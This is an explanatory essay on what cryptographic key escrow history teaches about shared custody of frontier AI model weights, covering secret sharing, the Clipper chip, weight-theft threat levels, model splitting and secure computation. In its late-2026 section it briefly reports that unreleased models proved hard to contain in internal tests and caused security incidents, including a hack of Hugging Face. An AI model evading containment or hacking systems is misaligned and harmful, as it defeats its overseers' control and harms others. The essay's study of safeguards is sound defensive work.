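# Lessons from cryptographic key escrow for shared custody of frontier AI model weights

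## Model weights, escrowed keys and divided secrets

Key escrow is an arrangement in which a third party holds a key, or parts of one, that can open someone else's encrypted data. The US government proposed it in 1993 with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for telephones, and gave it up by the end of the decade, but governments have revived the idea several times since. A similar question now arises for the weights of frontier AI models (the most capable models of their day), because some proposals would stop any single company from using or releasing a dangerous model's weights without the consent of others. The history of key escrow is relevant to those proposals, but how it applies depends on what weights are and what dividing a key can do.

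### What weights are, and why a leak is permanent

The kind of AI model behind a chatbot is a very long calculation. The computer turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of fixed numbers called weights, and predicts the next piece of text. Training produces the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the predictions fit an enormous body of data, and the final weights are saved as a file.

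RAND (2024), the American policy research organization, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model costs far less, which RAND puts at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone who copies the weights file therefore avoids nearly all of the training cost. The thief still needs computing power and the model's architecture, which determines where each number in the file goes. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights because it is small and many employees need to know it.

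RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Such a leak is irreversible because the copy runs without any further contact with the owner, and it keeps working even if the owner trains a better model. The copy also lacks many of the company's safeguards, because filters on questions and answers, monitoring, and accounts that can be suspended all sit on the company's own servers. These safeguards matter more as models improve. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, record that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

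Model weights are self-contained, so a company can isolate them on secured servers, which makes custody possible. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, contrast weights with the know-how behind a model, which is scattered across code, documents, conversations and researchers' heads. But custody of one set of weights does not stop a rival from training an equivalent model, and doing so gets cheaper every year. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months.

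### Weights in storage and weights at work

Encryption scrambles a file using a long number called a key. A computer with the key can readily unscramble the file, which is otherwise unreadable. A 256-bit key has 2<sup>256</sup> possible values, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, which is too many for anyone to try. Yet the key takes up only 32 bytes and fits on a slip of paper. According to RAND, some frontier models already took up a terabyte or more in 2024, and a terabyte is about thirty billion times the size of the key. If no readable copy of the weights exists elsewhere, controlling them can come down to controlling the key.

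To serve users, however, the company's computers must decrypt the weights and load them into the memory of the chips that run the model. For a popular model, the weights stay there day and night. The European Commission's 2025 *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for developers of the most advanced models, treats stored weights and weights in use separately. Developers who sign it undertake to encrypt unreleased weights in storage and in transit, to decrypt them only into memory that does not persist, and to protect them during use, "as appropriate", by confidential computing. Confidential computing uses hardware that isolates part of a machine, decrypts data only there, and lets an outsider verify which program is running in it.

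Model weights are much harder to protect in use than in storage. RAND ranks defences on five security levels, from level 1 (enough to stop amateurs) to level 5 (plausibly enough to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states). It places strong encryption of stored weights, with the keys in a dedicated management system, at level 2. Confidential computing, which protects weights in use, appears only at level 4. RAND requires the isolated hardware to generate the key and never release it, run only code that auditors have checked and signed, and output only the model's answers. When RAND wrote in mid-2024, confidential computing for AI chips was still immature and had no protection against physical attack.

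Suppose several custodians (people or bodies that hold a key, a share of one or a copy of the weights under agreed rules) have divided the key to a stored file of encrypted weights. They control the file, because no one can decrypt it without enough of their shares. But once they agree to switch the model on, the shares no longer protect the weights. From then on, only the hardware and the rules about what code may run on it can keep a thief from getting the readable weights or the owner from using them in a forbidden way.

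### Dividing a key

Escrow is an old commercial practice in which a buyer deposits money with a neutral party, who releases it when the seller delivers. In key escrow, the owner of the data keeps a working key, and an agent keeps a duplicate to hand over when some condition is met, typically a court order. An agent with a complete duplicate could abuse it or let it be stolen, so the Clipper design divided the duplicate between two agents.

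Cutting a key in half is a poor way to divide it. Take the four-digit binary key 1011. There are sixteen possible keys of that length, and somebody who holds the first half, 10, has only four left to try. A better method uses exclusive-or, an operation that compares two binary digits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Toss a coin four times to get a random first share, say 0110. The exclusive-or of the key with that share is 1101, and this becomes the second share. Applying the same operation to the two shares brings back the key:

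| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Share B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Key | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The holder of 0110 has learned nothing about the key, because exactly one partner share would produce each of the sixteen possible keys, and the coin tosses made all sixteen equally likely. The same is true for the holder of 1101. The drawback is that the key is lost if either share is destroyed.

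Shamir (1979) found a way around this in *How to Share a Secret*. He started from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. With ordinary padlocks they need 462 locks, because each of the 462 possible groups of five needs a different lock that it cannot open. Each scientist carries 252 keys. Shamir replaced the locks and keys with a curve, which in the simplest case is a straight line.

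Say the secret is 7 and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. This is a 2-of-3 threshold, the threshold being the number of shares needed to act. Choose a random slope, here 3, and draw the line 7 + 3*x*. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which works like a clock with hours from 0 to 10, so that 13 becomes 2 and 16 becomes 5. Each custodian gets the height of the line at one point:

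- at *x* = 1, 7 + 3 = 10, so the first share is 10;
- at *x* = 2, 7 + 6 = 13, so the second share is 2;
- at *x* = 3, 7 + 9 = 16, so the third share is 5.

The secret is the line's height at *x* = 0, which nobody receives. The first two custodians can work it out by combining their points. From *x* = 1 to *x* = 2 the line goes from 10 to 2, a change of −8, which is the same as 3 on the eleven-hour clock, so the slope is 3. Subtracting the slope from the height at *x* = 1 gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7.

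One custodian alone learns nothing about the secret. The holder of 10 can draw a line from that point to any secret from 0 to 10 (a secret of 4 would need a slope of 6, a secret of 0 a slope of 10), and since the slope was random, no line is likelier than another. This depends on the clock arithmetic. With ordinary numbers and the same range of secrets and slopes, a first share of 20 could come only from a secret of 10 and a slope of 10, so its holder would know the secret.

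Higher thresholds use a curve instead of a line. LibreTexts' *Shamir Secret Sharing* describes the general method, which uses a polynomial whose value at zero is the secret and whose other coefficients are random. Two points determine a line, three determine a quadratic, and so on. Shamir recommended making one fewer share than twice the threshold. In a 3-of-5 scheme, a fire can destroy two shares and a thief can copy two of the remaining three, and the owner can still recover the key while the thief cannot. The custodians can also renew their shares without changing the secret. The line 7 + 5*x* hides the same 7 but gives shares 1, 6 and 0. Combining an old share with a new one gives a wrong answer, so a thief cannot collect shares slowly over the years.

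In practice one would encrypt the weights and divide only the key. Each share in such a scheme has to be as large as the secret, so five shares of a one-terabyte file would take five terabytes, against 160 bytes for five shares of its key. The key is vulnerable when it is reassembled. Shamir imagined a cheque-signing machine that accepts three executives' cards, builds a temporary copy of the signing key and then destroys it, so security depends on the machine really destroying the copy. Later systems, known as threshold cryptography, let each holder apply a share separately so that the whole key never exists in one place. This protects the key but not the weights, which still have to be decrypted before anyone can run them the ordinary way.

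### Two access rules

The same mathematics supports two quite different arrangements. Escrow lets the owner act alone and adds another way in:

> owner, **or** agents A and B together

Joint custody takes away the owner's power to act alone:

> owner **and** custodian, or any *k* of *n* holders

Shamir's cheque-signing example can produce either escrow or joint custody. Suppose a signature requires three shares. If the president has three shares and each executive has one, the president can sign alone and any three executives can sign together, as in escrow. If the president has only one share, like everyone else, the result is joint custody.

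With an owner and two outsiders, A and B, it is possible to write out every group that could open the file. (Neither A nor B can open it alone under any of these rules.)

| Who cooperates | Owner holds the only key | Escrow | Owner and A | Any 2 of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner alone | yes | yes | no | no |
| Owner and A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Owner and B | yes | yes | no | yes |
| A and B | no | yes | no | yes |
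| All of them | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Compared with the column for sole ownership, escrow only adds "yes" entries, and the "owner and A" rule only removes them. The 2-of-3 rule does both. It stops the owner from opening the file alone, but it also lets A and B open it without the owner, as escrow does. This second effect is easy to miss because people tend to describe threshold schemes simply as a restraint on everybody. An objection to escrow based on this extra means of access also applies to a *k*-of-*n* scheme whenever the outsiders hold enough shares to reach the threshold by themselves, but not to a scheme that always requires the owner's consent.

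A threshold scheme also lets holders block action. In a 3-of-5 scheme, any three holders can act or block action, while in a 4-of-5 scheme, any two can block it. Shamir noted that giving each member a veto could paralyse a group of "mutually suspicious individuals with conflicting interests", and proposed choosing *k* and *n* to avoid this.

Escrow only requires the owner to hand something over, but joint custody also requires the owner to give up the ability to read the weights alone, which an outsider will have trouble confirming. The company that trained the model had readable weights on its machines before anyone divided a key, and one forgotten or hidden copy makes the division pointless. RAND lists additional, less secure copies among the ways that thieves reach weights, and its second security level still allows for untracked copies inside a company's own network. The European Commission's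 chapter asks for an internal registry of every device and location that stores weights, which helps an honest owner keep track of copies but does little to show that a dishonest owner has none hidden.

Joint custody also differs from multi-party authorization, a rule within one organisation that at least two people must approve sensitive access. RAND recommends that, from level 3 upward, two people approve changes to sensitive code and several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of the weights. Such a rule restrains a rogue employee but not the company as a whole.

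### What a custodian is for

A custodian may guard against theft of the weights, misuse by their owner, or their loss. These aims conflict, and much confusion arises when people argue for custody to serve one aim but design it to serve another.

Protecting against theft requires a high threshold, few copies and few people. The custodians need not be independent of the owner, because a thief would still have to break into several places instead of one. Protecting against loss requires spare shares, spare copies and a low threshold, plus a way to recover the weights without the owner in case the company fails or its key-holders die. With five holders, a 5-of-5 rule forces a thief to steal every share, but losing a single share makes the weights permanently inaccessible. A 2-of-5 rule allows recovery after three shares are lost, but a thief needs to steal only two.

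To protect against misuse by the owner, the custodian must be independent, and the owner must not be able to reach the threshold through its own staff or people it pays. Such a custodian will also want to see what the owner does with the model after the weights are unlocked. This conflicts with protection against theft, because at level 4 RAND calls for a clear policy that third parties never get access to the weights or the protected machines that hold them. A recovery route meant for a failed company gives the custodians a way to use the weights without the owner, so it also requires safeguards against the custodians.

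At level 5, RAND accepts the risk of loss to prevent theft. It bars key-retrieval systems and every other alternative route to the keys, so a lost key cannot be recovered. This seems defensible for a dangerous model, because a developer can replace lost weights with time and money but cannot undo a theft. A company that sells access to the model may disagree, since losing every usable copy would mean paying for the training again while its customers wait.

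## The case for key escrow, from the Clipper chip to later designs

The purpose of key escrow was to provide an alternative route to the key, which RAND would forbid for the most sensitive weights. Defenders of escrow expected encryption to spread into every telephone and computer, and they thought most people would benefit. But they also expected encryption to end court-ordered wiretaps unless someone built in a means of access before the equipment went on sale.

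### The wiretap problem

In 1992 the US telephone company AT&T announced a device that plugged into an ordinary telephone, between the handset and the base, and encrypted calls with the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 1977 government cipher with a 56-bit key. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) recalls that the encryption made eavesdropping effectively infeasible with the technology of the time, for police as well as criminals. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and designs ciphers for the US government, hurriedly designed a replacement that allowed wiretaps. Officials then persuaded AT&T to use it.

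In a classified 1992 report, quoted in Jarvis and Martin's *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, the FBI warned that unregulated cryptography would create "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities". The bureau wanted legitimate users to have protection that their adversaries could not defeat, and it wanted police to be able to decrypt in real time. It also wanted to prohibit any cryptography that did not meet these requirements.

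The Clinton administration took up the first two aims but not the ban. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), issued on 16 April, announced a voluntary program built around the Clipper chip. Stewart Baker, the NSA's general counsel from 1992 to 1994, told Jarvis and Martin that Vice President Al Gore had said everything else required difficult and unsatisfying compromises, while key escrow "elegantly addresses the issue".

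### What the defenders argued

Supporters of escrow began their argument with existing law. Congress had provided for court-ordered wiretaps since 1968, and by 1994 about 37 states had their own wiretap statutes. Agents needed legal authority for a wiretap before asking for a key, so escrow did not widen these powers, a point the administration put first in its published answers to questions. Supporters argued that unbreakable encryption would change the law without a vote, by making valid court orders useless. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University and the best-known outside defender of escrow, said in 1995 that letting technology completely override electronic surveillance would be "folly". In the same remarks, which Elon University has archived, she called it a much safer bet to build in the capability and then govern its use by law and procedure.

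*The future of cryptography* (Denning, 1996) argues against Tim May, a writer and activist who had predicted that encryption would put communication, trade and taxation beyond the reach of any government, and who welcomed the prospect. Denning noted that May accepted that this would help tax evaders, money launderers and contract killers. She answered that liberty consists in just restraints that apply to everyone, and that few people would choose to live in a society where no court could reach any message or payment. They might still end up in one if encryption without court access became standard and nobody asked them.

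The public would also get stronger encryption in return. Clipper's cipher, Skipjack, came from the NSA and had an 80-bit key, which allowed about 17 million times as many keys as DES. The government invited outside cryptographers, including Denning, to examine it. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports their conclusion that it would take 36 years for the cost of trying every Skipjack key to fall to what it then cost to try every DES key. This assumes that computing costs halve every eighteen months, so that each of Skipjack's 24 extra bits adds eighteen months. In *Crime and Crypto on the Information Superhighway*, Denning (1995) added that the government could hardly issue a cipher this strong without a means of access, since criminals would almost certainly use it too.

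At a 1994 hearing, Senator Patrick Leahy asked why a criminal would buy a telephone that the government had announced it could tap. This was a fair question, since the scheme was voluntary. Denning conceded that criminals might avoid Clipper, but she thought market forces could make escrow the ordinary choice over time. Criminals would then use it because it was easy to find, or because they needed to talk to everybody else. Baker similarly recalled later that the NSA knew criminals, terrorists and hobbyists could write their own encryption, but expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit. He said the agency would gladly have settled for a guarantee that no company earning more than $10 million a year would write encryption.

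The defenders therefore needed escrowed equipment to become the default, but did not need every criminal to use it. They expected that few criminals would avoid it, or that those who did would make mistakes. This is a reasonable account of careless criminals, but it applies poorly to the sophisticated organisations Leahy had in mind, and the argument fails if the product does not sell.

There was real but limited evidence that encryption was causing harm. When the government made Clipper a federal standard in 1994, it acknowledged that police had so far encountered very little encryption, because it was expensive and difficult to use. Denning interviewed investigators in May 1995 and found numerous cases involving encryption, including espionage, embezzlement, child pornography and murder. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, cited an alleged plot in the Philippines to assassinate the Pope and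 bomb an American airliner. These cases show that the problem existed but not how often encryption defeated an investigation, and much of the argument for acting early rested on a forecast.

### Inside the Clipper system

Clipper used three kinds of key, each 80 bits long.

| Key | Who had it | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| Session key | The two telephones, for one call | That conversation |
| Unit key | One chip, with shares at two agencies | The session key of any call made with that chip |
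| Family key | Every chip, and the police decryption machine | The outer layer of the access field |

Denning and Smid's *Key Escrowing Today* (1994) describes how the system worked. Miles Smid managed the escrow program. The process began with programming the chips in a secure room, where officers from both escrow agencies had to be present. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal technical standards, and an office of the Treasury. If one officer needed to step out, everybody left, and only officers from both agencies together could reopen the door.

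A workstation combined random numbers from the two agencies with some arbitrary typing to generate a unit key and a random first share for each chip. The second share was the exclusive-or of the unit key and the first share, as with the four-digit key 1011 in the previous section. The workstation encrypted the shares and wrote them to floppy disks. Each agency's officers took four copies of their agency's share and put them in safes that needed two people to open. The programming equipment could handle about 120 chips an hour.

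To make a secure call, one caller pressed a button. The two telephones exchanged public numbers and used them to compute a new session key. An eavesdropper who saw only the public numbers could not compute it. Each telephone displayed four characters derived from the key, which the callers could read aloud to check that nobody had placed themselves between the two telephones. The chips then encrypted both sides of the conversation with Skipjack.

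Each chip also sent 128 bits that the designers called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained

- the chip's serial number (32 bits),
- the session key, encrypted under the unit key (80 bits), and
- a checksum (16 bits), a short number computed from other data so that the receiving chip could detect a false field.

The chip encrypted all of this again under the family key. A receiving chip would not decrypt the call until it had accepted the field, which was supposed to stop people from using Skipjack while leaving the police nothing to work with. (Blaze showed in 1994 that the checksum was too short to ensure this.)

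Suppose now that the police have a court order for one of the lines and hear only noise.

1. They feed the intercepted call into a decrypt processor, a personal computer with a special circuit board that holds the family key. The processor opens the outer layer of the access field and displays the chip's serial number. It cannot yet read the session key.
2. They send the serial number to both agencies, with a certificate that states who is investigating, the legal basis and duration of the wiretap, and which decrypt processor they will use. A government attorney has to confirm that the wiretap is lawful.
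3. Two officers from each agency take that agency's share out of the safe and carry it to the police on a disk.
4. The processor combines the shares into the unit key, uses the unit key to decrypt the session key, and uses the session key to decrypt the conversation. Because both directions of a call used the same session key, the unit key of either telephone was enough.
5. By the end of the authorised period the police erase the unit key and send each agency a confirmation.

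Denning and Smid hoped to eventually replace the couriers with encrypted links and get from certificate to decryption within two hours. When they wrote, the agencies had not yet released any operational key.

In the notation used earlier, the access rule was

> the two telephones, **or** agency A and agency B and police with a decrypt processor

and the second half of it is stricter than it looks. The agencies had the shares but neither the family key nor a processor, and the police had a processor but no shares. The people who programmed the chips could do neither job. Even two corrupt officers, one at each agency, would still have needed the family key and a recording of the call. In a report on a June 1994 workshop, NIST described recovering both shares as the only known way to get a session key. Denning judged that the risk from stolen or misused keys would be negligible, and for an attacker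 who had to go through the front door of the escrow system this seems a defensible estimate.

The system depended on two things that users could not check, one of which was the cipher. The government kept Skipjack secret so that nobody could build a product with the cipher but without the escrow, and it required hardware that resisted reverse engineering for the same reason. NIST estimated in *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) that the existing chip would resist reverse engineering for one to four years by a specialised laboratory with $1 million to $4 million to spend. Because the cipher was secret, anyone who distrusted the NSA had to rely on the outside reviewers.

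The other difficulty arose after the agencies released a key. A court order covers a particular line for a limited time, but a unit key could decrypt every call the chip had ever encrypted or would encrypt. When an industry group pointed this out, NIST replied that administrative procedures would control the key's use, and that later chips might add technical limits. The mathematics kept each agency from acting alone, but the designers relied on logs, erasure and audits by the Department of Justice to keep the police within the warrant once they had the unit key. Custodians of model weights face a similar difficulty in controlling how a model is used once they have unlocked it.

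NIST put the cost of the escrow system at about $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run.

### Making a voluntary standard the default

The administration approved Clipper as a federal standard in February 1994, over the objections of nearly every company and member of the public who commented. The standard was voluntary, even for federal agencies. The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) said that any American could buy and use any type of encryption, and that the administration had no intention of restricting domestic encryption or mandating a particular technology. The administration therefore had to rely on its own purchases and on export licences to make escrow the default.

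The purchases began with AT&T, which cooperated in return for the government's agreement to buy a significant quantity of the Clipper version of the company's telephone device. The figure in the 1993 announcement was several thousand devices, and each sold for more than $1,000. AT&T recalled the DES version, which soon disappeared from the market. Officials hoped other buyers would follow, partly because a secure telephone is useful only if the person at the other end has a compatible one.

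Export licences mattered to many more companies. US law treated encryption as a munition, and exporters generally could not sell products that used keys longer than 40 bits to keep data secret. Clipper products used 80-bit keys, which have about a trillion times as many possible values, and could be exported to most countries. Denning thought this would persuade manufacturers to adopt escrow. They could then sell one strong version of each product at home and abroad, instead of selling weak encryption everywhere or paying to develop two versions.

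The theory about the market was reasonable, but its first test went badly. Blaze records that AT&T was the only company to produce a full product based on Clipper.

Denning described a fallback in 1996. If encryption that the government could not open began to seriously undermine police work, legislation might require a licence for encryption products, though not for using them. Making, distributing, importing or exporting an unlicensed product would be illegal, but individuals could still write their own encryption for personal or educational use. She accepted that criminals would get hold of unlicensed products, but expected these to be scarcer, clumsier and incompatible with ordinary software. Licensing is more coherent than a purely voluntary scheme, because it does not depend on customers preferring escrow. But it would have meant giving up the promise of February 1994, which was a large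 part of what made the original proposal sound moderate.

### From federal agencies to private custodians

After Clipper the administration kept the idea and changed the custodian. The table gives the main steps.

| Date | Who would hold the spare key | What companies could export |
|---|---|---|
| February 1994 | Two federal agencies | Clipper products, with 80-bit keys |
| August 1995 (proposal) | Private agents approved by the government | Escrowed software with keys of up to 64 bits |
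| October 1996 | A trusted party, in some cases inside the customer's own organisation | Key-recovery products with keys of any length, and for two years 56-bit products from companies that promised to add key recovery |
| September 1999 | Nobody | Nearly all retail products, with keys of any length |

The 1995 proposal addressed several complaints about Clipper. Companies could put escrow into software, which cost less than a special chip, and they could use published ciphers such as DES. A private agent, not the government, would hold the keys. The customer could also ask for the key back, which Clipper had not allowed.

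That last feature gave businesses a reason of their own to want escrow. Denning cited AccessData, a Utah company that recovered encrypted files and was getting about eighteen calls a day from companies locked out of their own data. In roughly a third of cases, an employee had left on bad terms and refused to hand over the password. In another third, the employee had died, or had left amicably and forgotten to pass it on. The rest involved current staff who had lost their keys. Several commercial products already kept spare keys within the customer's organisation, and Bankers Trust, a bank, and Trusted Information Systems, a security company, had proposed escrow systems that outside agents could run.

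Companies' need to recover their own encrypted data was probably the defenders' best commercial argument for key escrow, but it did not extend to most telephone calls, which were the FBI's original concern. A company that loses the key to its accounts can no longer read them, so it has a reason to keep a spare. Once a telephone call has ended, only someone who recorded it needs a spare key.

Many governments and businesses abroad would also have to accept the scheme. In December 1995 a mostly European group of business associations proposed 17 principles under which companies would deposit keys with accredited parties, possibly within the company. Those parties would be liable for any misuse, and governments could get keys only by due process and for a limited time. In July 1996 Gore proposed a "global key management infrastructure" in which "trusted private sector parties" would hold the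 spare keys (IEEE, 1996). The administration now preferred to call the idea key recovery.

Gore announced the bargain over exports on 1 October 1996. In the *Statement of the Vice President* (1996), published by BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, he presented it as a way for Americans to use stronger encryption at home and abroad. A company could export 56-bit products at once if it committed to developing key recovery. Licences had to be renewed every six months, so a company that made no progress could lose its licence. Permission to export unescrowed 56-bit products would end after two years. Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, formed an alliance to work on the technology, and it later grew to more than fifty members.

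Under the October policy, police access would follow the rules of the customer's country and agreements between governments, according to a notice from IEEE (1996). Baker still thought years later that something like this might have worked. He told Jarvis and Martin that a company selling in Turkey could have kept the keys there and answered to Turkish courts, but that nobody in industry wanted to try it. Foreign customers would then have had to trust their own governments instead of the US government.

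The administration made escrow easier to accept, but less useful to investigators, by letting organisations keep their own spare keys. A bank that does so has little to fear from an outside custodian. But police investigating the bank would have to ask it for the key, which could alert it to the investigation.

Kehl and colleagues recount that the administration abandoned the requirement under pressure from industry and public interest groups, and that in September 1999 it removed nearly all restrictions on exporting retail encryption products.

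### Two designs for locked phones

The argument resumed in 2014, when Apple and then Google announced that their phones would encrypt stored data by default. The FBI's director, James Comey, complained that this would "allow people to place themselves beyond the law", as Kehl and colleagues record. The technical problem had changed since Clipper, because the police usually have the locked phone itself, whereas with a telephone call they have only a recording. Two designs published in 2018 made use of this physical access.

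Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect, called his design CLEAR, and the journalist Steven Levy described it in *Wired* that April. Ozzie wanted to give investigators access without letting them conduct remote or continuing surveillance. When first activated, each phone would generate an extra unlocking code, encrypt it with the manufacturer's public key, and store the result. Only the matching private key, which the manufacturer would keep in a guarded vault, could decrypt the code.

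Police with a warrant would read the encrypted code off the phone and send it to the manufacturer, whose staff would decrypt it and send it back. Using the code would trigger a chip that permanently froze the phone's contents. The police could then read the phone, but they could not plant evidence on it or quietly return it to its owner and keep monitoring it. Ozzie responded to concerns about the vault by arguing that manufacturers already guard similar secrets, the keys they use to sign software updates.

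CLEAR did not need Clipper's large store of unit keys, but it also no longer split the key between two agencies. The manufacturer was the only custodian, and possession of the phone replaced the second share. Critics, including the cryptographer Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins University, objected mainly to the vault, because one successful theft would expose every phone that relied on it to anyone who could get hold of the phone. The comparison with update keys is also only partly reassuring. A company seldom needs to certify an update, whereas police forces would send in phones every working day, so the vault would handle many more requests and involve many more people.

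Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, tried to make access unsuitable for mass or secret use even if somebody misused the system. In *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk* (2018), he proposed that each phone store a copy of its passcode in a protected component that the phone's ordinary software could write to but not read. To retrieve the passcode, investigators would have to connect to the phone physically, keep it through a long waiting period, and present the manufacturer's authorisation for that particular device. The wait would be a minor nuisance in a criminal investigation but a serious obstacle to someone trying to copy a phone during a border check or hotel stay and return it before the owner noticed.

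Under Savage's design, a thief who robbed the manufacturer would still need each phone and would have to wait out the delay. The design's security depends mostly on the phone's protected component. If someone finds a way to read the passcode directly from that component, neither the waiting period nor the manufacturer's authorisation would help, and every phone of that model probably has the same flaw. Green had raised this problem with CLEAR, which also depends on a chip that resists whoever is holding it. He pointed out that Apple had spent about five years on a processor with similar aims, and that by 2018 police forces could buy a tool that got past it.

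## The case for shared control of model weights

Most proposals for shared control of model weights are closer to joint custody than to escrow, since they would stop the owner from using or releasing a model without the agreement of others. Their supporters think some models are dangerous enough that no single employee or company should decide what happens to them. They disagree about how much the other parties should have a say in, such as copying the weights, releasing the model, or every use of it.

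### The motive in late 2026

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that the two companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, described models that had proved very hard to contain in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

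The sources are anonymous, but part of the evidence is public. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Unreleased models also caused some of the industry's worst security incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said the company had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. The point about internal models is fair, and it complicates the case for custody. A veto over release is fairly easy to design, because release is a single event that everyone can see. But a company can still run a model it never releases, and custodians who worry about that need a say over how the model is used.

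Parties may also want to divide control for reasons other than danger. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, define shared model governance as an arrangement in which nobody can train or run a model unless all the parties agree. They suggest it for investors who pool money for one model but have different requirements for its training, and for state-backed institutes that want to do research together across borders.

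### Two people inside one company

The least demanding form of shared control involves no outsiders. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) called for "two-party control" over every system a company uses to develop, train, host or run frontier models. Nobody would have standing access to the critical systems. An employee who needed access would give a coworker a business reason, and the coworker would approve it for a limited time.

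Anthropic compared shared control to a vault that two people must open with two keys, and to review rules in food production, medical devices and finance. It said that large technology companies already used such controls against insiders and the most capable attackers, and that small AI companies could afford them too. Anthropic was still putting them in place at the time. It wanted governments to start by requiring them in public contracts, from both AI developers and cloud providers. Many developers rent their computers from a few US cloud providers, so this requirement would affect much of the industry before anyone passed a regulation.

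RAND worked out its five security levels in more detail using interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The researchers sorted cyber operations into five categories by skill and resources, listed ways to reach a model's weights, and asked the experts which attackers could carry out each attack. The published scores are rough averages, and the experts sometimes disagreed sharply. The levels are therefore based on informed judgement, and nobody has measured how often a company at a given level would prevent the theft of its weights.

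At level 3, where approval by several people begins, RAND also recommends narrow interfaces to the weights. Most people who work with a model need only its answers. If the company's software gives them nothing else, requests to copy the weights should become rare enough for several people to examine each one. The size of the file also helps, since moving terabytes out of a network is easier to notice than moving a short document.

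All five of RAND's security levels concern theft. RAND did not cover the misuse of legitimate access, and it addressed its recommendations to the companies. A company could reach level 5 and still release a dangerous model if the right employees approved. Two-person rules offer little protection to employees who distrust their executives, because the executives choose the approvers.

### Splitting the model

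A divided key stops protecting the weights once the custodians have decrypted them. In *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018), Martic, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind looked for a way to keep control divided while the model runs, so that every training step and every use would require each party's consent.

Their solution was to divide the model itself. A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which passes its results to the next. Suppose Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest. In each training step:

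1. Alice runs the input through her layer and sends the results to Bob.
2. Bob runs them through his layers and compares the model's answer with the correct one.
3. Bob works out how to adjust his own weights, and sends Alice the numbers she needs to adjust hers.

To use the finished model, they repeat the process without the corrections. Either can stop it by refusing to take part. If they divide the model before training starts, neither ever has a complete copy, so none can be forgotten or hidden.

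Splitting costs little in speed, but it lacks the mathematical guarantee of a divided key. Bob can throw away Alice's layer, put random numbers in its place and train the model until it works again. Martic and colleagues therefore measured security as a ratio:

> hardness = cost of restoring the model ÷ cost of training it from the start

The cost of restoring is the cost of the cheapest available method, so the ratio lies between 0 and 1. If a model cost $100 million to train and the hardness is 0.1, Bob can restore the model without Alice for $10 million.

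Researchers trained image classifiers and game-playing agents, wiped one layer at a time, and measured how much training it took to restore the original performance. The layer's type and position mattered more than the number of missing weights, which made little difference. Game-playing agents were harder to restore than image classifiers, because the person restoring them had no record of how the trained agent had played. Among the image classifiers, networks with shortcuts that carry results past some layers were easier to restore. This is discouraging because today's language models have similar shortcuts, although the experiments did not include language models.

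These measurements are also upper limits, since a faster way of restoring the model may exist. Martic and colleagues concluded only that splitting might be feasible in some settings where training is very expensive. The company in charge of training also has the data, code and computers to replace a missing layer, so a custodian who held one layer might only be able to delay the company.

### Computing on shares

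Cryptography offers stronger guarantees but adds much more computational overhead. In secure multi-party computation, the parties split every weight into random shares and do the model's arithmetic on the shares, so no party sees any of the weights.

Say a weight is 7, and three custodians share it using the eleven-hour clock from the earlier example of secret sharing. Their shares could be 4, 9 and 5, which add up to 18, or 7 on the clock. To double the weight, each custodian doubles their own share, without sending any messages. The shares become 8, 7 and 10, which add up to 25, or 3 on the clock. This matches the correct answer, 14, which is also 3 on the clock. But the custodians do need to exchange messages to multiply two secret numbers, and to do other operations that neural networks use constantly, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Finding out whether a secret number is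 negative takes several rounds of messages, and longer numbers need more rounds.

In *Federated Inference*, Seo, Catak and colleagues (2026) measured how long this takes. They designed their system for organisations that want to combine the predictions of separate models without showing one another the weights. The table gives the average time a small image classifier took to process one image.

| How the model ran | Time |
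|---|---|
| Normally | 0.5 milliseconds |
| With the secure arithmetic, one party | 94 milliseconds |
| Two parties | 466 milliseconds |
| Three parties | 1.2 seconds |
| Five parties | 3.3 seconds |

The calculation took several thousand times as long as normal with five parties. All the parties ran on one laptop, so these times exclude network delays. The classifier had about a million weights, or some four megabytes, and a one-terabyte model is more than 200,000 times as large. A chatbot also has to repeat its whole calculation for each new piece of text. Better hardware and methods would narrow the gap, but nobody could serve a frontier model to the public this way at anything like these speeds.

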